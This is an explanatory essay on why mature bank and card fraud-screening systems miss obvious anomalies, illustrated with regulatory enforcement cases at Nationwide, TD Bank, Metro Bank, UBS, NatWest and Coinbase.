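# Why mature production fraud systems miss anomalies a human reviewer would catch

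## How card payments and bank accounts are screened

Fraud screening is the checking of payments and accounts for signs of theft, deception or money laundering. Banks, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and payment processors (firms that handle card payments for shops) do most of it by computer, using fixed rules and statistical models, and send a small share of cases to human reviewers. These systems are mature, in that institutions test them before use, retune them for years and answer to regulators for some of them. Even so, they miss events that almost anyone would immediately see as absurd. The reasons vary from case to case because a payment passes through several steps, any of which can fail.

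Whether an anomaly is caught also depends on which of two systems the event went through. Card-fraud scoring rates a payment's fraud risk just before it is approved or declined, so it is designed to be fast. The processor Stripe decides in under 100 milliseconds, according to its *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. Mastercard advertises 125 milliseconds for its Decision Intelligence Pro score. The models behind such scores learn largely from chargebacks, the reversals that follow when cardholders dispute payments. Chargebacks are recorded because they cost somebody money, so the models get steady but delayed feedback.

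Transaction monitoring searches account activity for signs of money laundering or other crime, usually after the transactions have gone through. New York's rule for the institutions it regulates (reproduced by Justia) covers monitoring transactions "after their execution" and calls for detection scenarios (rules that describe a suspicious pattern) with threshold values and amounts. Much of the work happens in batches. FFIEC, the joint council of US banking regulators, publishes the manual that US bank examiners use. One part of it, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, describes staff reviewing daily, rolling 30-day and monthly reports. (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act.) Any resulting suspicious activity report often reaches the authorities long after the money has moved.

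Card fraud detection also has a slow stage, so the split between instant and slow screening is not perfectly clean. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a first check that has about a tenth of a second to run, relies on simple rules and models, and aims mainly to avoid blocking honest customers. It therefore leaves a large part of the fraud to a second check, which still looks for stolen cards rather than money laundering, but runs after the payment, uses more of the card's history, and sends alerts to human investigators.

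### One stolen card, step by step

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order a $900 laptop from an online shop. The shop's checkout page sends the card number, amount and delivery address to the shop's processor, which sends a request through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave out the card. Each party has information the others lack. The processor can examine the buyer's connection. Worldline, a processor, checks the buyer's location and looks for proxies that disguise it. It also reads the leading digits of the card number, which identify the issuer. The network and the issuer know the card's history. Visa sells issuers a score that draws on up to two years of account history, according to its *Risk Essentials*.

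A raw payment record provides little evidence on its own, so the system turns it into features, which are quantities such as the amount or the number of payments in the last hour. Nguyen and colleagues computed 13 features from each card's previous 24 hours, including the total spent in the same country. For the laptop, the most informative feature might be that this is the card's third electronics order in ten minutes. But preparing features also discards information. The same researchers clipped amounts to a range of 0 to 1,000 to remove outliers, so their model received the same amount for a payment of 1,000 as for a payment of 50,000.

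The model then uses the features to calculate a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, writes this as P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the payment is fraud (y = 1) given its features x. Worldline's scores run from 0.01 to 100, and it tells merchants to read them as percentages. Stripe's scores run from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the classic risk score is the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning, which is an advance notice of suspected fraud, so it covers only fraud that gets reported. Stripe now also offers a score for fraud of any kind, including cases that issuers settle internally and never report to the card network.

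Screening systems combine the model with rules. *ARMS* describes a system in which each rule pairs a condition with an action (accept, alert or decline) and can use the model's score, the features or both. A priority order determines which rule applies when two conflict, and staff can switch any rule on or off at any time. A rule about large amounts can therefore decline a payment that the model scored as harmless, and a high-priority accept rule can approve one that it scored as suspicious.

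The alert threshold is the score or amount above which a system blocks an event or sends it to a person. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* lists the default thresholds. Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more, which it classes as high risk. It allows payments that score from 65 to 74, which it classes as "elevated" risk, but on some plans it also queues them for review. If the laptop order scored 68 and the network approved it, the payment would already be approved when it joined the queue. Stripe is now replacing the fixed block rule with settings that range from "maximize protection" to "maximize revenue" and use separate models. Under both systems, the merchant can influence how much fraud to accept.

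In retail banking, the customer is often the first person to look at an alert, after getting a message asking about the payment. According to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), if the customer doesn't answer, the alert goes to a fraud specialist, who works from internal and external records and past patterns. Teams drop the alerts they have no time for, or sometimes put them in a backlog.

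This takes far longer than the scoring did. On the live system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and only 30% within a day. Most of the rest were blocked within a week or ten days. More than 90% of the cards were used for at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud. If a reviewer correctly identifies the laptop order as fraud on Thursday, the laptop may have shipped two days earlier.

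Last, the institution stores the outcome as a label, the record of whether a past event was fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that uses a weighted combination of two models, one trained on investigators' verdicts on recent alerts and the other on labels that arrive later. Investigators' verdicts arrive quickly, but they cover only what the system flagged. *FAA Framework* (2025) reports that live systems therefore also send a random sample of payments to manual review, whatever their score. This can uncover kinds of fraud that are new to the model, but fraud that is neither sampled nor reported gets no label.

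### Cash in a bank account

Now suppose the thief belongs to a ring that resells laptops for cash and deposits $9,500 a day into a bank account. No cardholder will dispute these deposits, so the bank has to notice them on its own. The FFIEC warns of a similar case, in which a bank discovers that its filter for structuring, the splitting of cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit, reacts only when a day's cash exceeds $10,000. The filter therefore misses the deposits slightly under the limit that structuring produces.

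The simplest monitoring is a printed or on-screen list of transactions above an amount that management chose. Larger banks use automated systems that apply many overlapping rules, some to all accounts and some only to riskier groups. The more adaptive systems compare an account with its own history or with similar accounts, and flag out-of-profile events, which are far from normal for that account or others like it. Comparing an account only with its own history can mislead, as in FFIEC's example of a check-cashing business that regularly deposits large sums of cash. A business of that kind should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, but the deposits look normal because they match the account's past activity.

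After an alert, staff compare the activity with what the bank knows about the customer. Many unusual transactions are innocent, and FFIEC gives the examples of a house sale, an inheritance and a gift. For that reason, the deadline for filing a suspicious activity report runs from when a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, not from the alert. The bank then has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. An investigator recommends whether to file, an authorized person or committee decides, and the bank should document its reasons either way.

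The FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment". Banks do not have to establish that a crime took place, since that is law enforcement's job. A report therefore records that somebody at the bank was suspicious, which makes it a much weaker label than a chargeback.

### Who builds and checks the systems

For card payments, networks and processors build most of the scores discussed here, and the issuer makes the final decision on whether to approve a payment. Mastercard, for example, supplies a single score that issuers feed into their own authorisation process. Merchants choose how strictly to screen payments and, according to Stripe's documentation, are responsible for those they accept, including any that later prove fraudulent. The card networks run monitoring programmes for merchants with too many disputes and fraud warnings.

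A bank's management sets the thresholds for transaction monitoring and has to be able to explain them. The FFIEC expects someone independent to validate the system's programming and effectiveness. New York's more detailed rule requires testing of the data mapping, scenario logic and output, both before and after a system goes live.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking regulators, also covers statistical models at US banks. It describes good practice in validation, which means judging whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. Validation includes reviewing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use. One test the guidance mentions is running the model on data that wasn't used to build it. Validation should normally come before first use,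 and experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout. The same practices apply to models from outside vendors, even though a vendor may not disclose its code and data.

However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A plain cash limit of $10,000 is therefore not a "model" under the guidance, and anti-money-laundering examiners are responsible for checking it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that US regulators proposed new programme rules in April and July, and that the Federal Reserve's version would focus this supervision on "significant or systemic" failures. Failing to flag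 a single payment, even an obviously abnormal one, would probably not qualify.

### Counting hits and misses

A small invented example fixes the terms. A system screens 1,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent, and flags 20.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 (misses) | 976 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

In an example with 1,000 payments, 10 are fraudulent, and the system flags 20 payments, 6 of them fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent, is 1%. According to Stripe, the real rate for online payments is closer to 1 in 1,000, and a lower base rate makes it harder to flag fraud without also flagging many honest customers. The 14 honest payments that the system flags are false alarms, or false positives. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 6 out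 of 20, or 30%. Recall, the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Lowering the alert threshold generally raises recall and adds false alarms.

A miss, or false negative, is a fraudulent event that nobody stops or reports in time. The table shows four, but there may be more, because a real system's labels record only the frauds that came to light. If a reviewer wrongly clears one of the six flagged frauds, the system's recall stays at 60%, but the bank has five misses.

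### Five places where a miss can arise

1. **The system never received the event.** Stripe gives no risk level to payments from a business that has opted out of scoring. With subscriptions billed through Stripe, the fraud models score only the first payment, although the rules run on all of them.
2. **The model or the rules rated it low.** The event arrived, but its features resembled those of honest payments, or no rule described it.
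3. **It fell just under the threshold.** The laptop order at 64 instead of 68 would have reached no queue. The ring's $9,500 deposits sit below a $10,000 filter in the same way.
4. **A reviewer dismissed it.** The alert worked, a person examined the case, and the person decided it was innocent.
5. **The alert or the decision came too late.** The system or the reviewer got the right answer after the goods or the money had gone.

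A case can involve more than one of these. For example, an alert that sits in a backlog for a week is late, and if the team then drops it, nobody examines it.

When people call a missed fraud obvious, they mean it is obvious to someone who is shown the account, its history and the strange payment, and who usually knows that something went wrong. In the first three places, nobody was shown the case. In the fourth, a reviewer saw it and let it go, which is one reason to ask how accurate reviewers are before assuming that a person would have done better. To catch the four unflagged frauds in the table, a reviewer would first have had to find them among 980 payments that nobody had picked out.

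## One missed fraud in detail: £26 million in eight days at Nationwide

Nationwide, a British lender owned by its customers, is the world's largest building society. In 2021 one of its personal accounts received £26.01 million of fraudulently claimed government money in eight days. Nationwide's transaction monitoring raised no alert until the following month, when Nationwide was already freezing the account because the tax authority had spotted the fraud first. Staff had noticed the account much earlier and reported it internally three times before the £26 million arrived, but Nationwide left the account open.

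Most of the details come from the *Final Notice* (2025) in which the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explained why it was fining Nationwide £44 million. Nationwide settled in return for a 30% discount, so no tribunal tested the FCA's account. The taxpayer bore the loss, and Nationwide (2025) said in its reply that it did not believe the weaknesses had cost any customer money. It also said that it had found the weaknesses through its own reviews and voluntarily reported them to the FCA.

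The money came from the furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of employees left without work by the pandemic. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, handled the claims. Only employers with a UK payroll could apply, but the form accepted personal as well as business bank accounts, according to *Furlough portal is open* (2020), a guide by the law firm Irwin Mitchell from the day the portal opened. The FCA calls the account holder "Customer A". Judging by the figures, Pinsent Masons' *14,000 online whistleblowers prompt HMRC crack down on furlough fraud* describes the same case. It reports that a man in India who had never been to the UK registered four companies in London and claimed for more than 2,700 nonexistent employees.

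HMRC recovered £26.54 million from five Nationwide accounts, and £820,687 is still missing. HMRC's staff blog *We're winners tackling economic crime* (2022) describes a £26.5 million freezing order as the department's largest ever. Magistrates can grant such orders, and the forfeiture that follows, without a criminal conviction. HMRC and the FCA concluded that this was fraud, but no jury has ruled on it.

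### How strange the payments were

Customer A held a FlexBasic account, a limited product for people who can't open a standard one. The account had very little activity before March 2020. The only money it had ever received from outside was £40.86, apparently from a payment service company, and no salary ever went into it.

The FCA counts 24 furlough payments. The last four were each above £6 million and seem to make up the £26.01 million. That leaves 20 earlier payments totalling £1.35 million over 13 months, an average of £67,500 each, so the average payment grew almost a hundredfold. The account holder had declared an annual income of £80,000, and the deposits over those eight days were about 325 times that amount.

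The same sums may have looked fairly ordinary to the payer. The scheme capped claims at £2,500 a month for each employee, so 2,700 invented employees could support a one-month claim of £6.75 million, close to the size of each of the last four payments. A payment of that size is unremarkable for a large employer but absurd when it goes to a nearly unused personal account, and Nationwide was best placed to see that it did.

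HMRC is also open to criticism. According to Pinsent Masons, HMRC said fraud was very hard to spot at first because there were so many claims and they had to be paid at once. But HMRC made the four largest payments about a year into the scheme, after Nationwide had already learned that HMRC was interested in this account.

### Why no automated check stopped the money

Nationwide had a rule that sent payments above £1 million to the anti-money-laundering team for a person to examine, but it covered only CHAPS (large same-day transfers in pounds), SWIFT (international transfers) and SEPA (transfers in euros). It left out BACS, the system that British employers and government departments use for routine payments such as wages and benefits. HMRC paid all of Customer A's claims by BACS, so the rule did not apply to four payments that were each more than six times the limit. This miss occurred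 in the first of the five places and is the plainest kind of coverage gap, meaning a type of payment, account or fact that the detection system never receives.

The gap was fairly easy to find. The government's guidance, *Claim for wages through the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme*, told employers that the money would arrive by BACS. Nationwide knew by May 2020 that around 5,000 of its personal accounts had received furlough or other Covid grants. Nobody seems to have connected these facts and asked what would happen if one of those payments was very large.

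Adding BACS to the rule would have caught the last four payments but probably none of the first 20. Catching those required comparing the account's activity with its history or with what the customer had told Nationwide, and the system had little ability to do either before 2021. Nationwide had specific rules for its high-risk customers, but these were only about 2,000 of its 18 million customers in 2020. It had rated Customer A as standard risk, and it applied the same thresholds to all standard-risk customers, whatever their income or habits. Investigators looked at a customer's circumstances only after a rule had triggered.

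None of the first 20 payments triggered an alert. This was mostly a failure at the second place, because no rule described a dormant personal account that suddenly starts receiving other people's wages. It may also have been a failure at the third. A senior member of Nationwide's financial crime staff complained in 2020 that the alert thresholds were "very high", but the FCA doesn't publish them, so it is impossible to tell how close the smaller payments came to triggering an alert.

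Nationwide had already had a warning about this. In January 2020 it answered questions from the FCA about a different customer, whom the authorities were investigating for investment fraud. That customer had declared an income of £37,500 and then received two credits of £40,000 and one of £50,000, none of which triggered an alert. Nationwide explained that the monitoring system did not receive customers' expected income. It considered lowering the thresholds but decided against it, partly because false alarms would rise steeply and partly because a larger overhaul was under way. That August, consultants examining the proposed new rules found that several depended on salary data the system still wasn't receiving.

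The monitoring did eventually flag the £26 million, but too late to matter. It ran at the start of each month on the previous month's transactions, and staff then had 20 working days to investigate. Stephenson Harwood's *Nationwide's AML fine* points out that almost two months could pass before anyone investigated a suspicious transaction. For example, a payment on 3 May would produce an alert at the beginning of June and might wait until nearly the end of June for a decision. This delay belongs in the fifth place.

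From 30 April 2021, Customer A withdrew £1.17 million from the accounts, mostly through a rapid money-transfer service and another well-known money service business (a firm that changes or transmits money). About £250,000 of this was later recovered. In August 2020, the consultants had recommended that Nationwide consider daily or weekly runs, which they thought the industry was moving towards. Even a weekly run might have produced an alert while the large payments were still arriving.

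Nationwide also had no real-time fraud monitoring of incoming payments, whereas the card systems described earlier can decline a suspicious payment in a fraction of a second. This is another miss in the first place, and it is easy to overlook because a customer who receives stolen money has no reason to complain.

Customer A opened a first account in 2014 with an address that contained the word "office", despite claiming to own and live in the property. Over seven years the customer made five material changes of address. Nationwide's systems flagged neither the addresses nor the changes. When Nationwide investigated after the fraud, it found that none of the addresses was residential. Two appeared to be virtual offices or storage facilities, and one had links to 59,666 companies.

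These details make the case look obvious in hindsight, and a person reading the forms might well have questioned the word "storage". The checks on new customers failed because no rule treated the address as odd, even though it was there to read. Transaction monitoring missed the fraud because that system worked without the customer's details.

One automated check did work. Nationwide's application screening linked an address that Customer A had used in July 2019 to a suspected fraud network, and it matched the customer's name and address to that network again in July 2020. Nationwide declined the new application, but this had no effect on the customer's existing account, which kept receiving furlough money.

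Nationwide is therefore a poor test of how well-built systems fail. By 2019 its own staff had acknowledged that the monitoring was "far too narrow". Consultants that year placed Nationwide at stage two of five for maturity and comparable institutions at stage four. The controls the FCA describes are rules with fixed thresholds, and there is no sign that a statistical model ever scored these payments. Almost any system that compared the account with its own history should have flagged a jump from £40.86 to £26 million. The case is good evidence of how a large institution can miss an obvious event despite spending years reviewing its controls, but it reveals very little about why a good model might give such an event a low score.

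### What the staff noticed

Someone first raised the alarm in July 2020, after the match with the fraud network. By then the account had received about £100,000 of furlough money. The internal report mentioned the suspected network, the payments and the declared income of £80,000. The reviewer therefore had much of the relevant information, but decided that the activity was not suspicious.

This miss occurred at the fourth place. According to the FCA, the reviewer gave too little thought to why money meant for a company's employees was going to an individual. The assessment also left out the customer's other applications and transaction history, and the large transfers to a money service business from an account that had barely been active before April. The FCA believes a fuller review would have made Nationwide much more likely to send a suspicious activity report to the UK's National Crime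 Agency at that point. The FCA made that judgement with hindsight, but Nationwide already had the missing information in its records.

Another explanation, which puts more blame on Nationwide and less on the reviewer, is that managers knowingly let customers run businesses through personal accounts. Nationwide offered no business current accounts, and its terms banned customers from using personal ones for business, but many did so anyway. In October 2016 its internal auditors counted about 2,700 accounts that were clearly handling business transactions. These received between 40 and 2,700 credits a month, against four for the average personal customer. In 2017 managers decided to tolerate the practice until Nationwide launched a business account, and they kept to that decision until about April 2020, when Nationwide cancelled the launch.

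Meanwhile, business users accounted for 10% of all monitoring alerts and internal reports of suspicion, according to a February 2018 risk assessment. A large share of these never led to a report to the authorities. Nationwide recognised that false alarms about business use were taking up the time of an investigation team already at full capacity, and that business activity might come to seem normal.

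Nationwide asked new customers about their personal income, occupation and lifestyle, so a reviewer judging such a case usually had no record of what the business did or how much money it should expect. In the investment fraud case, staff had also spotted unusual activity but could not confirm a suspicion from the information they held. The FCA gives this lack of business information as one reason for the flawed decision on Customer A. It seems plausible that the reviewer had also grown used to seeing business payments in personal accounts, but the FCA doesn't say whether this was so.

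Customer A's account stood out even among the furlough accounts. Over the life of the scheme, 5,191 personal accounts at Nationwide received £64.6 million, about 42% of which went to Customer A. The other accounts averaged roughly £7,200 each. Customer A's £100,000 in July 2020 was already far above that average.

Internal auditors found the account again in December 2020, this time while studying business use. They treated furlough payments as a sign of it and identified Customer A as the customer who had received the most. On 17 December, months before the £26 million arrived, they reported that the furlough money was going abroad through a money service business and that the claims might be fraudulent.

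The auditors' discovery is the best evidence in the case that people can catch what automated monitoring misses. They ranked personal accounts by the furlough money each had received and looked at the top of the list, rather than examining individual payments more closely. A computer could have produced that list every week once somebody thought to ask for it. The auditors contributed the knowledge that furlough payments didn't belong in personal accounts, which the monthly rules lacked.

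Nationwide alerted the authorities in January 2021. The FCA found no evidence that it then asked Customer A for more information, restricted the account or tried to close it. The FCA believed that if Nationwide had done so, the customer could not have received any more furlough money there. Of the five places, the fifth comes closest to describing this case, because effective action came too late, but it doesn't quite fit, because the bank's detection was early and correct.

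A third group of staff, in the call centre, became suspicious of the account activity on 10 March 2021, when Customer A sent Nationwide a message through its website. They reported the activity, but the anti-money-laundering team closed the matter under what Nationwide called the three-month rule, under which staff did not have to report the same type of activity again within three months of an earlier report.

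Nationwide had adopted the rule to reduce duplicates. The FCA called it inappropriate because the law requires a bank to report its suspicions as soon as practicable and makes no exception for recent reports. Stephenson Harwood adds that National Crime Agency guidance from December 2025 tells firms to file a new report when fresh information strengthens a suspicion. This failure also belongs in the fourth place, because a human team closed a valid report. The team could do so without believing the customer was innocent, because someone had already reported the same thing.

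Customer A applied for three current accounts and three savings accounts while receiving the furlough payments. Nationwide declined or blocked the current accounts because of a fraud alert, but it opened the savings accounts in April, May and June 2021. One opened two days after the first payment above £6 million, and the customer moved a significant part of the furlough money into two of the savings accounts.

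## Payments and facts that never reach the detection system

Nationwide's rule for payments above £1 million missed the furlough money because it didn't cover BACS. Other institutions have had much larger gaps of this kind. Improving the model doesn't close them, because a model can only score the records it receives.

Regulators and courts have described five such cases in detail since 2021, at NatWest, Metro Bank, TD Bank, Coinbase Europe and the American brokerage of UBS. All five concern transaction monitoring rather than card-fraud scoring. This may reflect what regulators publish more than where gaps occur, since a bank that loses money on unscreened card payments can fix the problem quietly. Each institution settled or pleaded guilty, so the facts are largely undisputed, but no trial tested them.

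### A payment type left out

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted, its automated monitoring skipped 92% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These more than 14.6 billion transactions were worth over $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value, so the unscreened payments were smaller on average than the screened ones.

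TD's managers chose most of these gaps in monitoring. The bank began restricting what it screened in 2008. After about 2011 it monitored no domestic ACH payments (the electronic transfers used for American wages and bills, like BACS in Britain), no transfers between its own accounts and few cheques. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* calls the omission intentional. In 2012 staff raised the risk rating of ACH payments, largely because nobody was monitoring them, and proposed new rules, but an executive rejected the proposal. The bank expected its compliance budget to stay flat, and other employees who tried again in 2019 and 2020 also failed.

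Other gaps look more like neglect. In about 2011, TD switched off several rules for large cash activity by businesses, intending to test them, adjust the thresholds and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. There is no sign that anyone decided large cash deposits no longer needed watching. After 2008, the bank also did not systematically review whether its exclusions still made sense.

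TD at first overlooked payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, and later chose to delay monitoring them effectively. It offered Zelle from April 2017 but screened none of the payments until 2020, when it added them to two existing rules for wire transfers. Those rules were triggered by more than $10,000 of deposits or $9,000 of transfers within five days, but personal customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. The activity that would have triggered the rules therefore "effectively could not occur", in the Justice Department's words. In July 2021 executives told a regulator that TD was monitoring Zelle, which was true only in that the two rules covered it. Staff kept asking for rules that would work, but managers put the project on hold later that year.

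From 2014 to late 2022, TD added no rules for the payments it did screen, made no substantive changes to the existing rules and removed at least nine. None of its rules were designed to detect changes in a customer's own behaviour.

The $18.3 trillion is a poor measure of how much crime TD missed, because the Department of Justice describes the excluded payments as a mix of lower and higher risk. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, puts the suspicious transactions that TD failed to report at about $1.5 billion. Much of the best-documented laundering didn't use the excluded payment types. Two criminal networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash that the switched-off rules might have flagged. Among the crimes that came to light, forgetting to restore a few cash rules seems to have done more damage than leaving out ACH. But nobody screened the ACH payments, so crimes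 that used them were less likely to be found.

### A broken or mislabelled data feed

Metro Bank, a British lender, intended to screen its customers' payments, but its monitoring system rejected some of them. The system, which went live in June 2016, accepted a transaction only if it already held a record of the account. A program copied new account records from another database, looking for a timestamp one day before the processing date. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record carried a timestamp one day after that date, so the program skipped it. The monitoring system then rejected every transaction on the account until the bank next updated the account's details.

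According to the FCA, this fault kept more than 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion, out of the system. It affected about 166,000 accounts and lasted three years. Most of those customers presumably had ordinary reasons for using a new account quickly, but criminals who open accounts to move stolen money are also eager to use them.

UBS's brokerage had less excuse, because FinCEN had already fined it $14.5 million in December 2018, partly for poor monitoring of foreign-currency wires. UBS said it expected a new system by mid-2019, but the system arrived in March 2021 and didn't work properly until 2023. In 2026 FinCEN fined UBS another $125 million and announced that UBS had failed to monitor more than 50,000 wires, worth over $10 billion, after the first fine. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) gives higher figures of more than 61,500 wires and $10.5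 billion. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, counts more than 60,000 wires.

The old system did partly monitor some of these. Before March 2021, it screened wires from ordinary brokerage accounts, but only as dollar amounts entering or leaving. It had no record of the foreign currency or the other party. A $200,000 wire to an unknown company abroad would have looked like any other $200,000 withdrawal.

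The new system was supposed to supply those facts, but several mundane errors prevented it from doing so reliably. UBS connected it to a partial feed of the wires even though a complete end-of-day feed was available. A payments team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and wires with the new label stopped reaching the system. UBS also stored counterparty information separately from the wires, with no shared identifier, so a program had to match the two by comparing other details. A rounded exchange rate could make the match fail. In a one-month sample from early 2022, more than 5% of the wires were missing from the system, and roughly another 12% lacked some counterparty information.

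At NatWest, payments reached the detection system mislabelled. Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer, became a customer in 2011 on the understanding that it would turn over about £15 million a year and that the bank would handle no cash for it. It deposited about £365 million in less than five years, at up to £1.8 million a day. Of the total, £264 million was cash. Some branches received the money in bin bags that tore under the weight, and their safes were too small for it. Staff at one cash centre noticed that the notes smelled musty, as if they had been stored for a long time.

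The monitoring system recorded cash paid in through those centres as cheques. The sentencing judge, Cockerill (2021), explained in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc* that the deposits therefore escaped the cash rules and came under weaker cheque rules, when there were any. NatWest sometimes switched off the cheque rules, for example because they produced too many alerts. A broader rule compared activity with past patterns across the bank, but it gave extra weight to cash and so gave these deposits too little weight as well. The Independent reported from the court that the mislabelling lasted from 2008 to March 2017 and affected around £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's payments.

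This is strong evidence that a person would have noticed, because anyone who handled the bags knew they didn't contain cheques. But the mislabelling doesn't fully explain the failure. The monitoring system still raised 10 alerts about the company, and staff made 11 internal reports. One of the rules triggered was for large cheque deposits. NatWest's own barrister told the court that the activity "did not go under the radar". Investigators had repeated chances to stop it, and the bank reported nothing to the authorities about Fowler Oldfield itself until the police contacted it.

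At Coinbase Europe, part of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, transactions did reach the monitoring system, and 16 of its 21 rules worked as designed. The other five compared the blockchain address involved in a transaction (roughly, the account number) with lists of addresses linked to crime. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) describes three configuration faults that stopped the system from matching some transactions to the lists. As a result, the system did not fully screen over 30.4 million transactions, 31% of the total in the year to April 2022. Coinbase said it made three coding errors inadvertently and fixed them within two to three weeks of finding them, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025).

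Faulty data feeds seem to be common. The law firm Hickman & Rose's commentary *Metro Bank* notes that the FCA had criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC, Santander and Metro within three years, and that bad input data was a recurring problem.

### Facts held in another database

Sometimes the payment arrives intact and correctly labelled, but the fact that makes it suspicious is stored elsewhere. NatWest's relationship manager for Fowler Oldfield kept notes on a platform that the alert investigators couldn't open. In June 2014 the manager recorded a "significant" change in the business, with "significant money laundering implications". Investigators asked for access in April 2015, and the bank has no record of whether they got it. They also worked without the customer's risk rating and the forms describing what the business was supposed to do, although Cockerill noted that the investigators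 hadn't asked for these.

During a clean-up of customer records, NatWest changed Fowler Oldfield's line of business from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". In December 2013, just after the large cash deposits had begun, a second clean-up recalculated risk using line-of-business codes and wrongly cut the company's rating from high to low. NatWest could not establish for certain that the new business description caused the lower rating.

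UBS rated one American customer, a professor, as low risk. He moved to Russia in 2013 to work at a technical university there and didn't tell UBS. Over the following years he received more than $2 million from an account in his own name in Russia, gave his adviser a Russian phone number, and logged in 14 times in under nine months, 13 of them from Russia. FinCEN does not accuse him of a crime, and moving one's own money between countries is ordinary. UBS staff closed two alerts about the wires because public sources showed that he worked at the Russian university, but they didn't add this missing fact to his profile, which UBS didn't update until 2022.

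Better integration would have helped in both cases, but in the professor's case the people who closed the alerts already had the missing fact and only needed to pass it on.

### Patterns spread over many cards or accounts

A system that examines one account at a time can have complete data on every account and still miss a scheme that uses dozens of them. Thieves can run such a scheme by making small charges on many stolen cards, and money launderers do so by using accounts in other people's names.

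Da Ying Sze, whom TD's staff knew as David, moved about $474 million through the bank between 2018 and 2021. He used shell companies and other people's accounts, some of which had a clean history. One day in July 2020, he made a $372,000 cash transaction at a New York branch while the account holder sat in the background, then another for $290,000 at a second branch. The scheme was obvious to branch staff, and one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

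Sze was the link between those accounts, but TD left his name out of more than 500 reports of cash transactions, covering over $400 million. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and identify the person who carried them out as well as the account holder. Without Sze's name, a system designed to connect accounts through the person making the deposits would have lacked the data to do so.

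Adding up activity across accounts did make the network stand out. Throughout 2020 the executive in charge of TD's US anti-money-laundering programme received reports that totalled purchases of official bank cheques. The February report highlighted two of Sze's companies for buying $8.5 million of them, almost all with cash. The executive didn't read the reports closely, wrongly assuming that colleagues were getting them too. A simple total put the right names at the top, as it did in the list that Nationwide's auditors drew up, but this time nobody acted on it.

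A different laundering group had accounts at TD for at least five shell companies, and the same people were authorised to sign for all of them. The bank had this information from the day the accounts opened in 2021, but it filed no report until law enforcement called 13 months later. By then the group had moved nearly $120 million.

Missing accounts can also distort the monitoring of a customer's other accounts. When Metro reviewed the transactions missing from its monitoring, it also had to rescreen 290,011 other accounts belonging to the same customers, which the system had monitored all along. Some rules used a customer's total activity across all accounts, and those totals were wrong when an account was missing.

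### Why testing the model does not reveal the gap

Validation uses past payments from the same records that feed the model, so a payment that never reached the system is also missing from the test.

In the earlier invented example, the system flagged six of 10 frauds, a recall of 60%. Suppose the bank also handles another 1,000 payments of a type that it never sends to the system, and that these contain another 10 frauds. The testers still have only the original 1,000 payments and still measure 60%. In reality the bank catches six frauds out of 20, or 30%. In general:

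actual recall = (share of fraud that reaches the system) × (recall measured on what reaches it)

Improving the model can raise only the second number. If the model caught nine of the first 10 frauds, the test would show 90% recall, but actual recall would be 45%. The first number is hard to estimate because it depends on how much fraud is in payments that nobody checked. It can also differ from the share of payments covered, so TD's 8% coverage doesn't mean that TD could catch at most 8% of the crime.

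Unlike money laundering, card fraud can lead to chargebacks, which arrive whether or not the detection system scored the payment. If someone checks chargebacks against the system's scores, those with no match can point to some of the payments it never scored.

UBS is the best real example. It tested data quality before its new system went live and produced monthly reports on the model's performance afterwards, but none of those reports showed a problem. According to FinCEN, this happened because no team was responsible for tracing the wire data all the way back to its source. Staff had also come across clues in a separate manual report, which was meant for commodities accounts but sometimes picked up wires from other accounts by mistake. They closed those alerts as "not in scope of the manual control" without checking whether anything else was monitoring the wires. The gap came to light only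 after FinCEN and other regulators asked whether the new system covered these wires.

Metro found its timestamp fault partly by luck, while testing an upgrade to a different system. Coinbase is an exception, because an outside review in 2022, which the Central Bank of Ireland also calls a model validation exercise, found two of its three faults. The transactions were in the system, so a tester could compare the matches the rules made with those they should have made. To find data that never reached the system, validation needs records from outside it.

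### Reconciling payments processed with payments screened

The standard remedy is a bookkeeping check. The bank counts the payments it processed in a day, using the systems that moved the money, then compares that total with the number its monitoring system received and accounts for any difference. Until December 2022, UBS also lacked an exception queue, which holds records the monitoring system can't process so that staff can repair them.

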